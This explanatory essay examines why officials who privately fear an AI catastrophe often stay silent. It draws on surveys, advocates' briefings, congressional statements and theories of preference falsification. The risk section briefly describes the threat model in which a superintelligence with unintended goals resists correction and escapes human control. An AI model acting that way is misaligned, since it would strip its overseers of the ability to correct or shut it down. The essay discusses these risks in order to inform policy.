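# Why officials who privately fear an AI catastrophe often do not act on it

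## What does it mean for an official to believe in AI catastrophe and not act?

Before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, some members of the US Congress privately praised the book, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. None would yet endorse it in public, according to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) by Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

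Campaigners tell many stories like this one, but the stories are harder to interpret than they look. An official can praise a book without agreeing with its thesis. A member of Congress who does agree may have no bill to vote for, and an official who has done nothing about AI may never have come across the argument.

### The risk, and who believes in it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. Some of this risk comes from misuse, such as somebody using a capable model to design a pathogen. Soares worries most about the systems themselves. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. AI research is intellectual work, so an AGI could help to build its successor, which could help to build the next. Researchers call this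 process recursive self-improvement, and it might end in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at virtually all intellectual work. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody has a dependable way to check that a trained system has the goals its developers wanted. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop people from correcting it, since correction would interfere with those goals, and it might well succeed.

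Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also includes cases where people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. Loss of control requires AI systems that have the capabilities to escape human control and a propensity to use them that way. According to the report, experts disagree about both its likelihood and its severity.

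The most quoted numbers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. One question was about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a later study that adapted the question, reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean that far above the median implies that a minority gave very high answers. The survey is three years old, and publishing AI papers doesn't make anyone a good forecaster. But a catastrophe doesn't have to be probable to justify policy, since governments regulate airliners and nuclear reactors to prevent disasters that are far smaller and far less likely.

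Some people at AI companies also do work that seems at odds with their fears, and some of them put the risk higher. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that developers who believe this carry on anyway, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible rivals.

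Plenty of informed people are unconvinced. A Lawfare review of Soares's book called its thesis unproven because it depends on unsettled questions: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presented a different survey as a corrective to media hype. Only 3% of researchers in that survey named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. That result is compatible with the 5% median, because a researcher can think extinction a one-in-twenty possibility and still worry more about harms that are already happening. Officials, too, can think the risk is real without putting it first.

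### From belief to policy

When an official's belief becomes policy, it does so in roughly six steps. The official hears the argument, accepts it, ranks it above other issues, says so publicly, and sponsors or votes for a measure, which somebody then has to enforce. Some officials skip steps. A minister can draft a rule without giving a speech, and a legislator can vote for safety reporting to prevent fraud or protect children, without thinking about extinction.

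Saying so publicly means stating on the record, under the official's own name, that the risk is real. Some public remarks about AI risk don't meet this standard. At a House roundtable, Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might amount to "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, an article on Rep. Dave Min's congressional website. Crane was on the record, but he was asking whether the risk was real, not stating that it was. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of Soares's book, collects politicians' remarks, but several of them only report that knowledgeable people are worried, which commits the speakers to very little.

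Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, proposed a shorter scale in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). His definitions are:

- Level 0: the official knows that serious people see a big problem
- Level 1: the official is "convinced of AI x-risks" (existential risks, meaning extinction or comparably permanent ruin)
- Level 2: engaged, "actively pushing for existential safety"
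- Level 3: a champion, who will push for safety measures "even at some cost" or without allies

Political will, for Segerie, is the sum of these levels over everyone who sets, enforces or narrates policy. He reports that his median meeting with a senior policymaker starts below Level 0. (That is one man's impression, and he makes his living from such meetings, as he points out himself.)

The scale does not separate private concern from public concern. A senator who is terrified and tells nobody is at Level 1, and so is a senator who gives speeches about extinction but pushes for no action. A commenter on Segerie's post suggested a finer scale, from 0 to 7, which separates "privately concerned" from "publicly concerned", and Segerie accepted it. The table compares both scales with the six steps.

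| Step | Segerie's level | Commenter's level |
|---|---|---|
| Hears the argument | 0 | 1 (knows the idea) or 2 (knows that serious people worry) |
| Accepts it | 1 | 3 (privately concerned) |
| Ranks it above other issues | no separate level | no separate level |
| Says so publicly | no separate level | 4 (publicly concerned) |
| Sponsors or votes for a measure | 2, or 3 if it is costly | 5 (one step taken), 6 (regular effort at real cost) or 7 (brings other politicians along) |
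| Sees it enforced | no separate level | no separate level |

Neither scale includes a step for ranking the risk against other priorities, though many officials probably stop at that step. Segerie describes a minister's chief of staff with twenty other priorities, and remarks that nobody prioritises a problem they expect to arrive after they have left office. Officials may also rank the risk low because they weigh it against AI's benefits. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, an essay on how concern about AI spreads, points out that people who learn more about the dangers of powerful AI may also learn more about its benefits, and decide that the benefits are worth the risk.

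Enforcement presumably has no level because it isn't a trait of one person, but Segerie does discuss it. He thinks the European Union's AI Act might lead to no meaningful penalties even when companies plainly fail to comply, and he cites the weak enforcement of the EU's earlier law on social media platforms.

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules against superintelligence, argues in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that the second step, acceptance, is the easy part. His own sequence is attention, information, persuasion and action, and he says his organisation more or less skips persuasion because lawmakers who learn about the risk of extinction care about it without further prompting. In his account, the harder parts are getting their attention beforehand and giving them something concrete to do afterwards.

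A critic in the comments drew a distinction, which seems right, between signing a vague statement and fighting for a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. Signing is easy, and information may be enough to get a signature, but nobody will fight for such a law without accepting the worldview behind it. Alfour replied that he would welcome a sharper account of which actions are "real", and that he aims for a sequence of publicly verifiable acts of rising difficulty. Such a sequence would help, because an official gives up nothing by agreeing in a half-hour meeting. Only a choice that requires sacrifice can distinguish an official who nodded politely from one who would give up a committee seat over AI catastrophe, though both can be described as believing in it.

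### Five officials who look the same

The public record shows little of what officials privately believe about AI catastrophe. *What Washington Says About AGI* used an AI model to search for statements on AI by every current member of Congress, and found no substantial quotes from 151 of them. Those members may never have heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, may have rejected it, or may privately fear it is right. The officials described below are invented, and each works in a government whose policy on catastrophic AI risk hasn't changed.

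A member of parliament sits on a digital affairs committee and has had a dozen briefings on AI, all about deepfakes, copyright and data centres. She says nothing about the risk of extinction because nobody has ever mentioned it to her. Segerie and Alfour both think that most policymakers are in her position.

An official who has heard the argument for AI catastrophe and rejected it may be wrong about the risk, but he isn't failing to act on his beliefs. A senator might give two scientists an hour, ask good questions, and conclude that AI companies are exaggerating the danger to promote their product. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that British parliamentarians sometimes give this reason. The group's staff answer that scientists without a company to promote, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, give the same warning.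 Officials elsewhere may distrust the argument because of who is making it. Segerie relays a remark by the policy writer Dean Ball that "AGI" sounds like an American imperialist construct in global policy circles.

A congressman reads a book on AI extinction during a flight and tells the author he can't find a flaw in the argument. He accepts it but says nothing publicly, and his next forty press releases are about a naval shipyard. If a reporter asks him about the argument and he laughs it off as science fiction, he is no longer just silent. He is engaging in what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which means publicly misrepresenting what one privately thinks because of social pressure. He may also have what he considers good reasons for his silence, or be working on the problem privately.

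A second senator tells a hearing that superintelligence could end the human race. A month later she votes against a bill that would require safety tests, saying its definitions are sloppy. A commenter on *What Washington Says About AGI* who works in policy wrote that because every bill has flaws, a politician can voice concern about a problem and still find an excuse to oppose every measure that addresses it. One such vote doesn't prove that the senator is making excuses, since the definitions may really be sloppy, but a long run of them would be much stronger evidence.

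In 2023 Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing the House's AI task force and doubted that Congress needed to crack down on those systems, as POLITICO reported in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. He said that being scared wasn't enough for legislation, and that he would need to know what threat or harm a law was meant to stop. That is a fair thing for a legislator to ask, and calling him a hypocrite assumes there was a suitable bill he could have voted for.

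An official who appears to have done nothing may have acted and been blocked. Suppose a junior minister drafts a licensing rule for the largest AI systems, but the finance ministry objects and the draft never reaches the cabinet. The finance ministry is a veto point, a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a measure. Outsiders see no speech, bill or vote, so her record looks the same as that of a member of parliament who has never heard of the risk of AI catastrophe. Blocked action is easier to spot when it happens in public. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that Soares describes as more or less requiring annual safety reports from AI companies, and the governor vetoed it.

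### What each kind of official can do alone

An official is anyone in a policy role: elected members, ministers, appointees, civil servants and legislative staff. This excludes people who have left government, who can behave quite differently. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) lists praise, by name, from a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and former National Security Council staff, while many serving members of the legislative and executive branches declined to comment publicly.

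A backbench legislator, meaning one with no government or leadership post, can give speeches, question ministers or witnesses, propose a bill, and cast one vote out of 435 in the US House of Representatives or 650 in the British House of Commons. These actions can attract attention even when the legislator has little power to change the law. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His office calls the bill the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. Sanders could announce the bill alone, but passing it would require majorities in both chambers and, barring a veto override, the president's signature.

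The chair of a congressional committee largely decides which bills get a hearing and a committee vote, and so can often block a bill almost alone, but needs other members' support to pass one. Chairs of British select committees run inquiries and question ministers, but have no such power over bills. A minister can do more alone than either kind of chair, including directing a department's staff, setting its priorities, and sometimes issuing rules under existing laws. Ministers still need the cabinet and parliament for new legislation, and a British minister who publicly contradicts government policy is expected to resign.

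An agency scientist tests AI systems and writes the assessments that other people rely on. She decides very little herself and usually needs permission to speak publicly about policy. A staffer has no vote and speaks in somebody else's name, but staffers draft the bills, choose which memos reach the boss and control who gets a meeting. Segerie argues that people at this level are worth talking to because a law depends on the adviser who drafts it, the minister who prioritises it and the office that enforces it.

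Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, concedes that the Washington officials who share his fears lack the power to solve the problem unless far more officials, in the United States and abroad, join them. Alfour concludes from the same limits that campaigners have to work out a separate action for each person they persuade. Whether an official has failed to act also depends on what their job allows. A staffer who never speaks publicly but gets a frank memo about loss of control to a senator has done much of what the job allows, while a minister who commissions the same memo and does nothing with it has not.

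## How many officials are privately worried, and how is it known?

Nobody knows how many officials privately fear an AI catastrophe. A good estimate would require a confidential survey that asks a random sample of legislators about catastrophe, and nobody appears to have run one. The available evidence consists of advocates' accounts of their own meetings, counts of public statements, and surveys that either asked other people about catastrophe or asked officials about something else. Most of this evidence suggests that the typical legislator knows little about the subject, though some legislators are probably worried and keeping quiet.

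### What officials tell advocates

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd or the Northern Ireland Assembly. She held eight more meetings with only staff present.

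She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, which mostly meant they occasionally used a chatbot for tasks like drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more but had little time to learn. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituency work, and some members of the Lords have none. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian listened to her explain the risks and replied that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it.

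Few of these legislators can have been hiding a fear of superintelligence, because few knew enough about AI to have formed one. But when García Martínez asked them to support ControlAI's campaign statement publicly, one in three did. That figure measures how many legislators will sign a statement after a 45-minute briefing, not how many were worried beforehand.

The wording of the statement matters too. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, quotes the version in use in 2026. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whatever the signatory thinks. In the signatory's own voice, it adds that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should bring in binding regulation of the most powerful systems. An MP could sign all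 of that and still doubt that AI will kill everyone. Signing is nevertheless a public act on a subject that almost no legislator had touched. When the campaign began, according to lgonza, only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk. (lgonza belongs to a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. The article puts the number of signatories at 125 by May 2026.)

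Selection probably inflates the one-in-three figure. García Martínez began with parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI and only later turned to cold emails, which were likely to draw replies from the more curious recipients. The same bias makes the familiarity figure more striking, because less curious parliamentarians presumably knew even less.

She also says that parliamentarians don't tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so she discounts compliments and looks for things that take some effort, such as a signature, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event.

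American staffers gave a similar impression two years earlier. In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil, then working with the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, mostly legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, reports that most had no firm opinion about AI risk and many readily agreed that it could be dangerous, though he had expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction. A few volunteered that they already worried about something like Skynet, the machine villain of the *Terminator* films.

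Staffers often seemed genuinely concerned about extinction but had no plans to work on it. Wasil paraphrases their attitude as "I'm glad someone else is thinking about this". About 10% of offices said their member was keen and might introduce or join a bill. Wasil counted about four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help move legislation.

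Wasil gives the same warning about politeness as García Martínez. He also presented loss of control and superintelligence as items in a longer list of threats and rarely dwelt on them, so a staffer who agreed that AI was dangerous may have been thinking about bioweapons. The meetings took place three and a half years ago, when ChatGPT was new and offices were desperate for anybody who could explain it. The meetings are useful now mainly because they show that a person can be concerned, uninformed and inactive at once without fearing embarrassment. These staffers told a stranger that they were worried, but they had, as Wasil puts it, a hundred other priorities.

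Nate Soares of MIRI tells the story that best fits the idea of a privately terrified official. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to say what they really thought about AI. The boldest remark any of them made was that future systems might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered, "My worries are much bigger than that", and described recursive self-improvement leading to a superintelligence that wipes out humanity, a process the official said could start within three years.

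Soares doesn't name the official and isn't free to share all the details of such dinners, so nobody can check whether this person has said the same thing in public or contradicted it. People have suggested to him that elected officials tell supporters what they want to hear, which is a reasonable suspicion because the head of MIRI was at the table. But a politician who only wanted to please the other guests could have agreed with them about Iran, and this official went well beyond anything they had dared to say.

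The members of Congress who praised Soares's book in private but wouldn't endorse it are weaker evidence, because he doesn't say how many there were. Soares says most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment, but they could have done so because they agreed and were afraid to say so, because they disagreed and were being polite, or because they hadn't read the book.

### What members of Congress say in public

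Public statements can at least be checked. *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI to search for them, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, gathered the statements. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored each member of Congress on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China. On the China scale, 0 meant that the member never mentioned China when discussing AI, 50 that China was one motive among several, and 100 that it was the only one. For existential risk, GPT-4o had instructions to look for worry about humanity and not just about the United States.

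The author lists 21 members of Congress who have publicly taken AGI seriously, but not all of them fear it. The author describes seven as caring mainly about beating China. Rep. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America falls behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". The author describes another four as concerned about safety only with a hedge, such as "somewhat" or "maybe". The author describes the other ten as worried without such a hedge, but cautions that one of them, Rep. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, has said very little on the subject.

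*What Washington Says About AGI* acknowledges that its scores are noisy, because language models are erratic at assigning numbers on a scale. Its author averaged the scores the model might give, weighted by their probability. If the model gives 90 and 30 equal probability, for example, the member gets 60. This reduces random jumps between runs, but it also makes a member whose statements are ambiguous look the same as one who is consistently moderate. The author checked many of the quotations and some of the scores by hand, found at least one small error in the quotations, and thought the scores reasonable. The named list is therefore more trustworthy than the plots, which seem to show that the members most worried about extinction are mostly Democrats. A commenter pointed out that an apparent cluster at the political extremes could arise just because Congress has few moderates.

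Claude found no substantial quotes for 151 members, but that number also depends on the search. A web search can miss remarks made at a town hall, in a local radio interview or in a newsletter to constituents.

Tokuda's case shows that shortening a quotation can change how worried an official seems. At a House hearing in the summer of 2025, she told Mark Beall, a witness from the advocacy group AI Policy Network, that "your testimony makes clear that" artificial superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats the world faces, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes what is plainly the same statement but starts at "Artificial superintelligence", leaving out the reference to Beall's testimony. "Makes clear" does imply that Tokuda accepted the point, but members of Congress routinely compliment witnesses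 by restating their testimony, and a reader of the shorter version can't tell that she was doing so.

Another member at the hearing, Rep. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He was only guessing, but he had no campaign to promote and knows his colleagues far better than an advocate does.

Segerie, whose four levels of political will appeared earlier, reported in the summer of 2026 that 40 current members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, based on a tracker kept by Beall's group. He places those discussions at Level 0 or Level 1, so by his account some of the 40 have shown only that they know serious people are concerned. He puts roughly three members at Level 3, the top level. He names Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who introduced a bill to make developers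 test advanced systems for loss of control and scheming before release, and Bernie Sanders, but says he may have forgotten somebody.

Segerie also writes that the total has risen from a handful in early 2023 and doubles about every five and a half months. These claims are inconsistent, because five members doubling at that pace would have become more than 700 by the summer of 2026, and Congress has 535. Going from five to 40 takes three doublings, or one every 13 months or so. The faster rate could describe a recent spurt but not the whole period. Segerie jokes that he wishes the trend were more solid. The count also predates September 2026, when LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties were floating proposals after a summer of incidents involving AI systems.

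Ministers' statements are even harder to interpret, because a minister speaks for a government. When the British technology department was asked in February 2026 how it was preparing for loss of control over AI, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied that "many experts" take the possibility seriously, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He could have given that answer whether or not he was worried himself. A year earlier Peter Kyle, who then headed the department, had gone further at the Munich Security Conference, in a speech that ControlAI shows to parliamentarians. Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", but that doesn't show how likely he thought it was.

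Statements can also overstate belief. The policy worker who commented on *What Washington Says About AGI* warned that some of the politicians who explain an issue best are also the most beholden to special interests. A member who gives a sophisticated speech on superintelligence may have learned about the subject from companies that want to build it. Counting speeches cannot correct for this, and votes are a poor check while there are so few bills on catastrophic risk to vote on.

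### What surveys add

A confidential survey should avoid some of these problems, because respondents aren't speaking to an audience or a reporter. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to one, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed it between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

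Respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. One in four put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more.

These numbers are high, and they come from people who have held real responsibility, but they are hard to reconcile with the same survey's results on catastrophe, which it defined as at least ten million deaths. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, reports that only 40% of respondents saw even a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050. So the median respondent thinks there is a one-in-three chance that AI escapes human control by 2036, but less than a one-in-twenty chance that it kills ten million people by 2050. One explanation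 is that respondents expect a loss of control to be mostly survivable. Another is that many of them pictured something smaller than humanity permanently losing control, such as a rogue program that nobody manages to delete. The press release describes the scenario as one with "no way to regain" control, which makes the second explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because people answer long surveys quickly.

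Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That group would include anyone whose estimate exactly matches their limit, and anyone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand but would accept none, so the figure does not show that most respondents are alarmed.

The institute's publicity makes the findings sound firmer than they are. The press release wrongly presents respondents' median probability of loss of control, 33%, as the share of respondents who expected it. According to Mauro's (2026) write-up of the launch event, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were "very confident" AI would slip out of human control within ten years, although the median probability was only one in three.

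The sample leans towards people who already care about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, which they say may overrepresent people who see AI as an important issue. About 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which runs a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, funded the work. The survey also has some overlap with Soares's circle. Soares approached seven national security professionals about his book, and five praised it strongly. A sixth, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan, gave a qualified comment and later co-wrote the survey's foreword.

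Only about 16 of the respondents with government experience (17%) had served in Congress, whether as members, staff or in its support agencies. The survey is still valuable because it reached many people who currently work in the US government, a group that co-author Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said her organisation had previously found very hard to reach. It closed just before the best-known AI incidents of 2026, so its answers can't be a reaction to them.

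In the press release, the Institute for Security and Technology says respondents agreed anonymously that mandatory regulation is necessary, but that this agreement "has not translated into broad public calls for the same". If that is right, it is direct evidence of a gap between private opinion and public speech. But the 93% support behind this claim comes from the 42 people who took the optional cybersecurity section, and the rules they supported were about AI-assisted cyberattacks, which someone could want without fearing a catastrophe.

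Legislators are hard to survey. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices, about 2%. That rate is normal for such surveys, and the respondents were broadly similar to state legislators overall, though slightly more Republican. But the questions were about things such as whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

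Britain has better polling. YouGov surveyed MPs for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. A separate YouGov poll for Appraise used a representative sample of more than 100 MPs. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* leads with the finding that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, a worry far removed from extinction.

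The 23% figure is a useful check on ControlAI because it comes from a professional pollster who asked MPs directly and had nothing to gain from finding them ignorant. It is close to García Martínez's estimate that 15–20% of the parliamentarians she met were more than somewhat familiar with AI. Her estimate is an advocate's impression, while the poll relies on self-assessment, and the two were taken more than a year apart. Even so, low awareness is the best-supported finding in this body of evidence.

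### Silent believers or uninformed officials

Depending on the source, the share of officials who count as worried runs from about 2% to 87%.

| Source | Who | What counts as worry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Washington Says About AGI* | All members of Congress | Public statements showing concern about AI's danger to humanity | 2–3% |
| Segerie | All members of Congress, mid-2026 | Has publicly discussed AGI or loss of control | 7% |
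| Akash and hath | Congressional staff, 2023 | Cares a lot and could help to move a bill | 6–8% of meetings |
| ControlAI | UK parliamentarians, 2024–25 | Signs a statement after a briefing | About 33% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | National security practitioners, 2026 | At least a 10% chance of global catastrophe by 2050 | About 25% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The same people | At least a 10% chance of AI outside human control within ten years | 87% |

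Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. The last two rows describe the same respondents, but the result rises from a quarter to nearly nine in ten when the question changes. Any single figure for "worried officials" therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

Advocates who meet officials tend to form one of two impressions. Soares thinks many officials already see the danger and keep quiet, while Segerie thinks most have never had a conversation about it. Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums don't know that serious people see a big problem, though he thinks national legislatures are somewhat more aware. Both men have an interest in their claims. Segerie's work is to have these conversations with policymakers, and Soares was promoting a book when he argued that the world was ready for blunt talk about extinction.

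Segerie's account fits ordinary legislators better. García Martínez's meetings, Wasil's meetings and an independent poll support it, as do the topics members of Congress raise when they are free to choose. At the April 2026 roundtable described by Rep. Dave Min's office, they asked about federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, AI-made pornography of real people, energy use, and models that might refuse to let soldiers fire. Only a few went further. Rep. Maxwell Frost of Florida said he had no faith that Congress would put guardrails in place, and pictured the house on fire in ten years. He said this on the record, which suggests that no strong taboo was keeping the others quiet.

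Staffers who know little about AI can still worry about it. The ones Wasil spoke to needed him to explain what a language model was, and many of them agreed that AI might end the world. This kind of worry is shallow. It comes from films and headlines, and a good lobbyist could presumably talk a staffer out of it the following week. An advocate who often encounters it may well report, truthfully, that Washington is full of frightened people, without having met anyone who would act if they felt safe doing so.

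Two-thirds of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed did not sign its statement. They had heard the argument, so lack of information doesn't explain their silence. Some will have disagreed, some will have wanted time to think, and some may have agreed but been afraid to sign. Soares's silent believers would be in the last group, but the one-in-three figure doesn't show how many fall into each group.

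His account looks strongest in national security. These officials know the subject, they give high estimates when they answer anonymously, and many have jobs that restrict what they may say. Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, wrote in the survey's foreword that this community had largely reached the right verdict, but that this had not been enough to move the institutions that need to act.

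The respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security world underestimates how fast AI is progressing, and one complained that it "does not yet feel the AGI". If they are right, the 111 respondents are an unusually alert minority and most of their colleagues are uninformed. But their colleagues may be just as worried and not say so. Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group hold a view but each believes that most of the others don't. A department full of worried people who never discuss their worry would produce the same complaints. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a survey of volunteers. They would have to ask a random sample of officials both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think.

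## Why do worried officials keep quiet?

The first official to say publicly that AI might kill everyone may look like a crank, but that risk falls as more officials say the same. Each worried official therefore has a reason to wait for others to speak first, and if they all wait, none of them finds out how many others are worried.

Campaigners like this explanation because it implies that they have many hidden allies. It may be right about some officials, but it can be used to explain almost any amount of silence, including that of people who aren't worried.

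### The cost of going first

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic, posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an anonymous ranking member of a committee (its most senior member from the minority party). "I think he's wrong," the member said of Coxon, adding that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility.

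This member wasn't hiding a fear of AI, but the remark is useful because it describes the penalty from the point of view of someone who imposes it. A legislator who does fear superintelligence needs the votes of colleagues like this one on hospitals and highways. If she predicts human extinction, they may take her less seriously on those issues too.

That last step is an inference. The member was describing people who "come to me", which sounds more like witnesses and lobbyists than fellow legislators. It is also odd that someone who thought the warning was wrong wanted anonymity to say so. Dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action that week, so perhaps expressing doubt had become risky too, at least among Democrats.

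The ranking member's rule of thumb makes some sense, because politicians constantly hear predictions of ruin from people who want something. A commenter on an essay by MIRI's Nate Soares pointed out that most people regularly hear that they should worry about some unlikely disaster because its consequences would be massive, and learn to ignore such claims without working through the probabilities. People who do this will be right about most doomsayers, but they will also ignore one who happens to be correct.

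Science fiction makes the problem worse, because most people first met the idea of machines exterminating humanity in a film. Soares recalls a podcast on which Senator Ted Cruz, who was somewhat dismissive, asked Elon Musk how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". An interviewer asked Vice President J.D. Vance a serious question, whether the government could pause AI that seemed to be getting out of control, but still distanced it from the *Terminator* films by saying it wasn't about "the ultimate Skynet scenario".

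Predicting a catastrophe can also damage a politician's reputation. If she warns that one will happen within ten years, she will look wrong for years even if she turns out to be right. Keeping quiet does her no harm if the catastrophe never comes, and if it does come, there may be no survivors to blame her.

Nobody seems to have measured how large the penalty is. Signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, plainly didn't finish Rep. Ted Lieu, who was co-chairing the House's AI task force a year later. (He has a computer science degree, which probably bought him some licence.)

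### Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

Timur Kuran set out his theory of preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He argues that people deciding what to say in public consider whether their words will change what the group does, how others will treat them, and how uncomfortable it is to hide what they think. In a large group one voice hardly affects the outcome, so people mostly weigh their reputation against the discomfort of hiding their views.

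Suppose the penalty for speaking is 10 when nobody else has spoken, and falls by 1 with every person who speaks. An official whose discomfort at hiding her view is 7.5 will keep quiet until three colleagues have spoken, when the penalty drops to 7. A colleague whose discomfort is 11 will speak at once, though the two may be equally afraid of AI.

Kuran's simplification fits a crowd better than a legislature, where one speech sometimes matters. It also fits poorly when the feared outcome is extinction. Somebody who expects everyone to die soon, including her own children, shouldn't care much about being laughed at. She might still stay silent because she thinks a speech would achieve nothing. But an official who stays silent for fear of mockery probably holds the belief less firmly than "terrified" suggests.

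Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's own view, while pluralistic ignorance means misjudging what others think, and either can happen without the other. A senator who makes the Skynet joke herself because she knows her colleagues would laugh at her is falsifying her view, but she is right about her colleagues. When the worried staff of a department each assume from the others' silence that the others are not worried, that is pluralistic ignorance, even though none of them has said anything false.

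Kuran treats preference falsification as lying about one's own views. A minister who has a report on loss of control on her desk but denies that her department has one is lying about a fact, so she is not falsifying her preferences. Kuran also distinguishes preference falsification from self-censorship, which means staying silent. Most silent officials who are hiding something are presumably only censoring themselves.

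Self-censorship still does damage, because an official who hides her fear also hides her reasons for it. Undecided colleagues then never hear the argument from someone they trust, though some of them might have agreed with her. Her silence partly explains their ignorance, so the uninformed legislators ControlAI keeps meeting aren't clear evidence against the theory that others are hiding their fear.

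Telling officials privately that their colleagues share their fear may not be enough to end the silence. Suppose all ten members of a committee fear an AI catastrophe, and each reads a private letter saying that all ten do. No member knows whether the others have read their letters, so a cautious member may still expect them to treat her as a crank. If the chair reads the letter aloud, every member knows that the others heard it too. Their shared fear is then common knowledge, and they have much less reason to hide it.

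The Center for AI Safety acknowledged that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and said its statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously. The signatures of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies created that knowledge about scientists and executives, but a worried member of Congress could learn very little from the signatures about what other members thought.

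### Ten legislators who all believe it

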